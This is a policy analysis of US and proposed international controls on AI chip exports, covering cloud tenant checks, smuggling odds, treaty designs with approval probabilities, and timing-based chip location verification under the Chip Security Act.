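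Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so an operator that wants an answer by the deadline of 17 February 2027 would need to apply by about 17 December, as would others in the same position. The threat works on operators that want the next generation of chips, but means much less to one that plans to run its present machines until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also call some of the rule's assertions about the legality of past deployments contestable, so the dispute may reach a court.

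The second part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are, because BIS judges the risk of diversion there to be unusually high. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter reports the sales, monthly according to Stan. The US also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, more licensing or a worse standing in its export system.

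### What the rule adds and removes

How many new licences a sale needs depends on who owns the data centre and who rents it.

| Servers go to | Licences before, in practice | Licences now |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned centre in Malaysia, no Chinese tenants | 0 | 1 |
| The same centre, Chinese tenants above the threshold | 0 | 1, on two separate grounds |
| American-owned centre in Malaysia, no Chinese tenants | 0 | 0, but the exporter reports |
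| American-owned centre in Malaysia, Chinese tenants above the threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Polish centre, no Chinese tenants | 0 (1 on paper, under the AI Diffusion Rule) | 0 |
| Polish centre, Chinese tenants above the threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Chinese-owned centre in Malaysia | 1 | 1 |
| Centre in Texas, any tenants | 0 | 0 |

For one server bound for Malaysia, the rule adds one approval, from BIS, and two checks. The seller now has to check the data centre's tenants as well as the data centre, and the operator has to check who owns those tenants. The rule also tightens a third check, at the chip factory, which now has fewer ways to verify a designer from a country that faces a licence requirement. It removes only the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced worldwide licence.

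The exemption for American buyers keeps the number of licences down where a few big cloud companies do most of the buying. It may also tempt smugglers, since the front companies in the Tampa and Houston cases were American. The exporter's reports would at least give BIS names to check.

The seller, the operator and the licensing officer all want to know who is behind the tenant, and they will usually rely on the tenant's own company documents to find out. If those documents are false, all three sign-offs can fail.

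### Asking for an untraceable company

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how hard it is to get a company whose owner nobody can trace. They wrote to firms that set up companies for clients, posing as consultants who wanted to incorporate and keep their business confidential. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some came from customers who looked harmless and lived in rich countries known for clean government. Others came from customers who resembled corrupt officials or people raising money for terrorists. Some emails mentioned the international rules on identifying customers or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers recorded whether each reply asked for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a passport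 or similar document. The international standard calls for firms to know the real owner.

In about 48% of the replies, firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity document at all. Telling firms about the rules didn't make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made firms much less likely to demand certified documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

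On average, a customer looking for a firm that asks for nothing would find one after four or five replies, and a customer who only needs to avoid providing a certified passport would find one after about two.

These rates don't transfer directly to clouds. Forming a company is cheap, and the firm that does it may never hear from the customer again. A cloud provider renting out 758 H100s at an assumed $2.50 an hour collects about $17 million a year, negotiates with the tenant for weeks and can watch what the tenant does. It also risks losing its supply of Nvidia chips. These differences suggest that clouds would fail less than 48% of the time.

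However, the experiment tested only whether firms asked for documents. It didn't include forged ones, so some of the firms that passed might still have accepted a fake. And if a small premium persuaded firms to ask fewer questions, $17 million a year might persuade a cloud company with unused capacity to do the same.

The result applies most directly to company registration, which happens before the cloud provider gets involved. A provider can ask every question on its list and still learn only that its customer is a properly registered company in Delaware or London. If the firm that registered the company never identified its owner, the provider has to find out by itself. The law has changed since the researchers sent their emails in the early 2010s. Congress passed an act in 2021 requiring most companies to tell the Treasury who owns them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies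 formed in the United States.

### Shopping around

A customer refused by one provider can try another. If each of *n* providers independently fails to spot a forbidden customer with probability *f*, the chance that at least one accepts the customer is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one provider fails | 3 providers | 10 providers | 50 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (no proper identification) | 86% | 99.9% | Nearly certain |
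| 22% (no identification at all) | 53% | 92% | Nearly certain |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

Customer checks work better for large orders because fewer providers can fill them. Very few companies can rent out 50,000 modern chips in one place, and most of those have compliance departments. Dozens or hundreds can probably rent out 800. If a buyer who should be refused tries fifty providers, each provider's check can fail no more than about once in 475 attempts to keep the buyer's chance of getting chips below 10%. With five providers, each check can fail about once in 48 attempts.

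A buyer can also split the order, as Ansari warned. The threshold applies to one data centre or one linked group, and doesn't add up what a tenant rents from unconnected operators. A buyer could get 3,000 H100s by renting 750 from each of four operators, but 100,000 would require more than 130 operators. Splitting suits a company that serves a finished model to users, since each site can work alone. Training one large model across scattered sites is much harder because the chips must constantly exchange results, and a network built for that might make the sites count as "linked".

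A smuggler who shops around after a refusal, or splits an order among several providers, depends on those providers not knowing about each other's customers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would report to one office, which could notice the same owner behind four accounts. The November rule creates licence files and reports on some exports, but no general register of tenants. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks that share suspicions about customers with each other, and Congress could protect cloud companies in the same way. A shared list of refused customers would have to name people as well as companies, because a smuggler can replace a company name in a day or two.

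Nobody has measured *f* for clouds. BIS could do so by adapting Findley, Nielson and Sharman's method and sending cloud providers a few hundred emails from invented AI start-ups.

### Cost, privacy and foreign clouds

Cloud companies complain mostly about lost business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. In early December, the firm's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed reports that Nvidia had told its AI server makers to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that banks had suspended loans for data-centre projects there.

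The $12.58 billion includes both delays and cancellations, and an unknown part of it is the Chinese business that the rule is meant to stop. The checks themselves cost little. If a thorough investigation of a tenant's owners costs $50,000, that is 0.3% of a year's rent at the threshold, and smaller tenants wouldn't need one. The five-country licence is harder to defend on cost, since it also delays a Malaysian hospital group with no Chinese connections.

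Private companies had started to impose checks of their own. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and one response was that this would "definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This limit is much looser than the government's. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent nearly half of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's limit, but would need a licence from BIS once Chinese companies used more than about 7.6% of them.

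Privacy was a serious objection to the 2024 proposal, which would have collected personal details on huge numbers of foreigners renting small servers. A threshold of 758 H100s removes most of this concern, because tenants of that size are companies, and the provider needs to know who owns them rather than what they compute. The exemption for recommender systems raises the concern again, because confirming that a tenant is using 5,000 chips to recommend videos requires inspecting its work. ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommenders and also trains language models, and the same chips can do both. A provider can learn something from power use and network traffic without reading any data, but a tenant with a reason to hide its work could probably disguise these too.

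A strong objection to the 2024 proposal was that customers would move to foreign clouds, because it bound only American companies and their resellers. The November rule applies to the chips wherever they are, so it also covers a provider in Dubai or Jakarta with new Nvidia hardware. It doesn't cover a provider using Huawei chips or smuggled ones. A foreign operator can also be complicit, as American officials suspect Megaspeed is, and then the company responsible for checking the customers is working for them.

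Chinese companies may also respond by smuggling more chips. If they lost all 670,000 of their rented H100-equivalents and replaced a quarter of them on the grey market, smuggling would rise by about 170,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the estimated total for 2025. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese labs will train at home and use foreign data centres to serve their models. That is compatible with more smuggling, since the labs would need more chips at home for training.

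The November rule leaves a gap inside the United States. It controls exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a server delivered to Texas. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in America and use it from abroad. American police can at least enter such a building without asking another government, and an American court can order its owner to cut off a tenant. But someone has to notice the tenant first, and the rule does not require the provider to look. According to Bloomberg Government, the Remote Access Security Act would require a licence for this kind of remote access too.

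## How many sign-offs do the proposed international regimes need?

The controls in force in December 2026 are American law plus measures that a few allies have added. Researchers and legislators have proposed ways to make them more international or harder to evade, and the proposals differ greatly in how many parties must sign off. Four designs cover most of that range. All four would apply to the server with eight Nvidia accelerators bound for a data centre in Malaysia, so it serves as the test case.

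### Four designs, one server

The least ambitious design is *matched controls*, which is roughly today's arrangement. The United States writes the rules, and its allies copy the parts that concern their own companies. Restricting chipmaking machines this way took three approvals, from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Malaysian server needs one approval, a BIS licence. Ten of the thirteen parties on its route get a chance to check it, all except the memory maker, the cloud customer and the licensing agency.

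Washington can move faster by acting first and collecting allied signatures later. A bill called the MATCH Act would take this further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that it would restrict sales and servicing of machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron and give partner governments 150 days to align their controls. That is about half the time Japan needed in 2023. The American restriction would apparently go ahead whatever the partners did, so a Dutch refusal would no longer block much. Negotiators have already softened the bill, replacing an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. Beijing objects to the whole approach, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes the bills as a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

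A *producers' agreement* would bind the few states that host the supply chain's chokepoints. Belfield counts five (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) and regards them all as allies. He argues that they already cooperate because they share a worry about China and value their ties to Washington. Al Ramiah and colleagues sketch a stricter version in which an alliance of producers sets quotas on the number of advanced chips each member's factories may make. One of their models is OPEC's oil quotas, a discouraging precedent because OPEC's members have often pumped more than they promised.

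A producers' agreement would need five approvals to start. A server shipped from Taiwan might then need two licences, one from Taipei and one from Washington, and would face the same ten checks. The advantage is that Taiwanese and Korean officials would be enforcing their own law instead of helping to enforce another country's.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' full proposal is far larger. They want a "pause button" that could stop any training run above a set amount of compute, wherever it happens. The Malaysian server would be subject to six approvals over its life. An international body certifies the chip's design. One regulator licenses its production within a quota, and another licenses its export. The cloud provider clears each large user. The chips run only while somebody renews their compute licence, and a model trained on them stays encrypted until an oversight body releases the key. The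 proposal also includes eight checks: inspections at component suppliers, factory audits, a worldwide chip registry, customs, data-centre audits, the cloud provider's customer records, the chips' own logs of their work, and surprise inspections of suspect sites.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the technical, tracing and legal parts of the scheme to a tripod that falls if it loses a leg. Each part needs rules, enforcement and verification. Taken literally, the comparison means that nine things must all work, and if each independently works 90% of the time, all nine work 39% of the time. The comparison probably understates how robust their design is, because several of the parts can cover for each other, as when a registry exposes a chip that customs missed.

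The compute licence is the most unusual piece because the chips stop if the licensing authority does nothing. A pause needs this, but it also puts honest operators at risk. If data centres renew their licences every three months and 99.5% of renewals go through on time, about one data centre in ten would lose service at least once over five years. Whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's data centres, and Ansari lists national sovereignty among the main obstacles to such controls.

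Belfield's *Secure Chips Agreement* borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its members to export nuclear material to states outside the IAEA's safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safety rules for large training runs, and members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met them. Belfield would build it in four phases:

1. Chip companies report every transfer to a registry. Six would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
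2. Each holder of a chip becomes responsible for it until the next one signs, and auditors check holders at random.
3. Chips carry built-in security features, including a way to verify where they are.
4. Members stop selling to countries that don't meet the agency's rules.

The random audits need surprisingly little work. If a buyer has diverted 5% of its registered chips, an auditor who picks 59 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing, whether the buyer owns two thousand chips or two million. (This assumes the auditor can tell a chip from a replica.)

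The first three phases need approval only from the five producers. The last phase could need fifteen approvals, because each producer must regulate its own AI companies, join the agency and agree to withhold chips. Importing countries add none. A country that stays out loses access to chips but doesn't stop others from joining, and one certificate would cover all the purchases of a country that joins.

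| Design | Approvals before it starts | Approvals for the Malaysian server | Checks on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Producers' agreement | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Pause button | 10 or more | 6, one of them recurring | 8 |
| Secure Chips Agreement | 5, rising to 15 | 1 for the whole country | The same 10, plus the registry, custody records, random audits and location |

Belfield addresses three objections to his own scheme. The first is that it would encourage smuggling. He replied in 2024 that existing controls already do so and that diversion was relatively small, though estimates for 2025 make it harder to call diversion small. The second is that the scheme would divide the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not, which he expects large importers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates,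 to resent. The third is that it would antagonise China. He says it would be gentler than the present rules because a country could regain access by accepting inspection. This is fair in principle, but Beijing seems very unlikely to let an agency made up of American allies inspect its data centres.

### The odds of starting

For the pause button in the table, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a council that could meet under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. The G7 would require seven approvals, but it would be odd for a chip regime to leave out Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and adding them makes ten. Al Ramiah and colleagues also draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members decide by consensus.

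The next table applies the multiplication rule, so it assumes independent answers and no second tries.

| Design | Approvals | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| Producers' agreement | 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| Pause button, G7 and three producers | 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Secure Chips Agreement, all parts | 15 | 4% | 21% | 46% | 86% |
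| Pause button, 42 states by consensus | 42 | 1 in 12,000 | 1.2% | 12% | 66% |

Reading down a column can mislead, since three close allies that fear the same rival are likely to have a higher *p* than 42 states that include Russia. A fairer comparison might set three allies at 0.95 against 42 states at 0.8, which makes the gap in their chances of unanimous agreement enormous. At least in small groups, the members' willingness matters more than their number. Five governments that each agree 95% of the time are slightly more likely to all agree than three at 90%.

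The odds in the Secure Chips Agreement row are probably too low, because a government that has regulated its own AI companies and joined the agency will rarely refuse the last step. If each government's three approvals always went together, the agreement would need five independent sign-offs instead of fifteen, and its odds at 0.9 per sign-off would rise from 21% to 59%. The true odds are presumably somewhere between those two figures.

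China doesn't fit the table. A producers' agreement can work without China because the agreement's purpose is to restrict what non-members get, but a worldwide pause needs China because Chinese factories also make AI chips. If China had a 30% chance of joining a pause, the pause would have at most a 30% chance of happening, however willing the other countries were. Belfield expects his proposed agency to begin without China.

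### Any five of seven

Most of these odds improve sharply if the regime can start without every state's agreement. Suppose seven states each independently have an 80% chance of agreeing. If all seven must agree, the regime has a 21% chance of starting.

Now suppose that any five of the seven states are enough. The chance that five particular states agree and the other two refuse is 0.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.0131. There are 21 ways to pick the five, so exactly five states agree 27.5% of the time. The same reasoning gives 36.7% for exactly six and 21.0% for all seven, so the chance that at least five agree is 85%.

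In general, if *n* states each agree independently with probability *p* and the regime needs at least *k* of them,

P(at least *k* agree) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* states out of *n*. The first concession is worth the most. With seven states at 0.8, excusing one raises the odds from 21% to 58%, excusing a second raises them to 85%, and a third takes them to 97%.

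A quorum makes a large difference in large groups. If 42 states each agree independently 90% of the time, they are unanimous 1.2% of the time, but at least 32 of them agree 99.8% of the time. Under the shared political climate from the earlier example, the odds of reaching the quorum fall to about 80%, while the odds of unanimity rise to about 34%. The quorum can absorb a few scattered refusals, but in a bad climate too many states refuse at once.

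The formula also treats states as interchangeable, which chip producers are not. Say the seven include Taiwan and the Netherlands, and that nobody can replace TSMC's factories or ASML's machines. A quorum of five that leaves out the Netherlands has the right number of signatures and no control over the machines that print the most advanced chips. The regime really needs both of those states plus any three of the other five, and the odds drop from 85% to

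0.8² × 0.942 = 60%.

Excusing all five others would raise this only to 64%. If a regime has *m* irreplaceable members, no quorum rule can raise its chances above *p*ᵐ.

A country's sign-off can be partly replaceable. If South Korea stayed out of a pact on high-bandwidth memory, the pact would still cover Micron, but it would not cover more than four-fifths of the market by revenue, except where American law applied to the Korean firms anyway.

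The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states. It came into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by all 44 states on a list, and three decades later it still isn't in force. The two treaties imposed different obligations, so the entry rule doesn't fully explain the difference. But if each listed state independently ratifies with probability *p* = 0.95, the chance that all 44 do is about 10%. The sensible rule for chips would require ratification by every irreplaceable producer and a set number of other states.

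Quorums can also work inside a chip. One possible feature Belfield describes is multiparty control, where a large training run starts only after several parties approve it cryptographically. Suppose each of seven key holders has a 99% chance of approving a legitimate run and a 5% chance of corruptly approving a forbidden one. If all seven must sign, 7% of legitimate runs fail. If one signature is enough, 30% of forbidden runs start. If any five signatures are enough, about one legitimate run in 30,000 fails and about one forbidden run in 170,000 starts. No series of single approvals, whatever its length, does that well on both counts. Most of the benefit would be lost if all seven key holders reported to one government.

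### Finding a chip by timing its answer

Location verification addresses a different problem, which is that today's checks depend on the honesty of hundreds of resellers and data-centre operators. A check built into the chip goes wherever the chip goes, so a handful of chipmakers take over much of the checking.

It works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that only this chip holds, and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most

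*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

away, where *c* is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip there and back. That comes to 150 kilometres for each thousandth of a second.

Suppose a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer after 4.5 milliseconds. The chip is no more than 675 kilometres away. It may in fact be 300 kilometres away at the end of a winding cable, because light moves about a third slower in glass fibre and cables seldom run straight. It cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres off, because an answer from there takes at least 17 milliseconds. (Belfield says a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late. Over that distance the delay would be tens of milliseconds, which makes it easier to spot.)

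A cheat can delay a reply to make a chip look further away than it is, but can't make it look closer by relaying messages, because relays add time. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is. A chip in Malaysia on a congested network might take 20 milliseconds to reply, which is equally consistent with a chip in Shenzhen. The verifier can keep asking and rely on the fastest reply. If only one reply in a hundred arrives without extra delay, 459 attempts give a 99% chance of getting at least one, and a server that asks every hour would make that many attempts in about 19 days.

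Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that puts the accuracy of timing-based location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. Timing also can't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't help with remote access. And it locates the secret key rather than the chip, so somebody who extracted the key could use a small computer in Malaysia to answer for a processor in Beijing.

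Even so, a timing check would have helped in the Supermicro case, where the auditors allegedly counted replicas, because a replica without a working chip can't sign a random number.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and combines server data with signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It covers more than 100,000 chips, which would be about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 even if all were recent models. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what happens to a company that declines (Voltgrid News). The signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, so they would not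 cover the H100s and A100s in several of the smuggling cases.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a legal requirement for location verification since the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. That August, supporters tried to add a version to the annual defence bill. It would have required exported chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" within a year (House Rules Committee, 2025). The attempt failed, and the bill came back in 2026 in a looser form.

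*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether an exported chip has been diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip), hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements or location signals. Only one of these is needed, and Commerce chooses which one.

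That choice matters more than anything else in the bill. Suppose company statements catch 10% of diversions, announced inspections catch 40% and location signals catch 90%. Depending on what Commerce picks, between 10% and 90% of diverted chips would go unnoticed. If the three checks were independent, requiring all of them would cut that to about 5%. A company statement is similar to the signed certificates that smugglers already provide. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice. The staged warehouse in the Supermicro case supports her objection.

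She also compares the deadlines with those of the 2025 bill.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must act | Commerce may act, within 2 years of the assessment |

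Commerce could move faster than these upper limits require. But if the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce took the maximum time, and the world's AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, that compute would be 2.5 times as large when the first mechanism became compulsory and about 39 times as large when the stronger ones did.

Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered an amendment in June that would have the Commerce Department look for ways to verify whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed". The word "accessed" could extend the search to remote access, which a chip's location alone can't reveal.

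In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed by Newsroom America. The staff put nothing in writing, Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, less than three weeks later the company began requiring some customers to use a tool that relies on signal timing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the requirements may be infeasible.

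Both claims may be true of different situations. It is clearly possible to time an answer from a cooperative customer's chip, but nobody has shown that this works reliably against a government that has the chip in its own laboratory and years to work on it.

Supporters point to a shortage of staff. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that BIS can't keep up with diversion on this scale without such a tool. It cites a Reuters report that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

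The bill itself needs several approvals to pass. In July 2026 the three main chip bills were set to join the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). These were the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December was the last one the sponsors needed from a legislator, and that the text was due within days. The defence bill still had to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Measures can also be dropped from the package. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure called the Gain AI Act.

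### One lock for every chip

Moving a check from hundreds of operators to one maker gets rid of the weakest operator, but it also means that a single flaw can defeat the check everywhere. Suppose location signals catch 95% of diverted chips while the mechanism holds, but there is a 10% chance each year that somebody finds a way to fake the answers, after which it catches nothing until the maker repairs it. In a year picked at random, the expected share of diverted chips that escape notice is

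0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

If conventional inspections miss 50%, the chip-based location check is far better on average. But it misses 100% in a bad year, and there is a 41% chance of at least one bad year over five years. Keeping the inspections as well cuts the average miss rate to about 7% and the bad-year rate to 50%, which is the argument against using location checks to save money on inspectors.

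A bad year or a late start does the most harm when the aim is to stop anyone from collecting enough chips for one dangerous project.

Ansari describes two ways to build stronger controls into a chip. One puts a supervising processor in a sealed box around the chip, which is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. The other scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off part of it. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker with a microscope would have to disable them one by one, but one who found a mistake in their shared design would defeat all ten thousand at once, a common-cause failure.

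Fixing a flaw can also be slow. A flaw in the silicon stays for the life of the chip. Makers can update firmware on chips they have already sold, so Al Ramiah and colleagues think a basic compute licence could be ready within a year, though they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

Ansari worries more about time. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms he reviews, those a treaty would need most, such as metering how much computation a chip does, are the least mature. He reports an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. Meanwhile, the concentration of chipmaking that would let a few governments impose them is eroding. Belfield saw no sign in 2024 that this concentration would change in the foreseeable future. Market shares in 2026 still support his account of the present, but Ansari is describing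 the next decade.

Ansari would address the single flaw by making tampering detectable, without requiring a perfect lock. IAEA inspectors need to know when somebody has broken a seal, and he would apply the same standard to chips. A chip that stopped responding or responded abnormally would prompt a visit. That makes the flaw less catastrophic, provided somebody is available to visit and the smuggler can't fake a healthy signal.

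It would also help to have different organizations run different parts of the check. Nvidia makes the chips, profits from selling them and provides the software that locates them. BIS or an allied agency could run the timing servers itself, and a different company could test the keys. A smuggler would then have to get past the chip, the timing servers and an inspector, all independent of one another. This adds three parties, but all of them serve as checks, and an honest buyer would hardly notice them.
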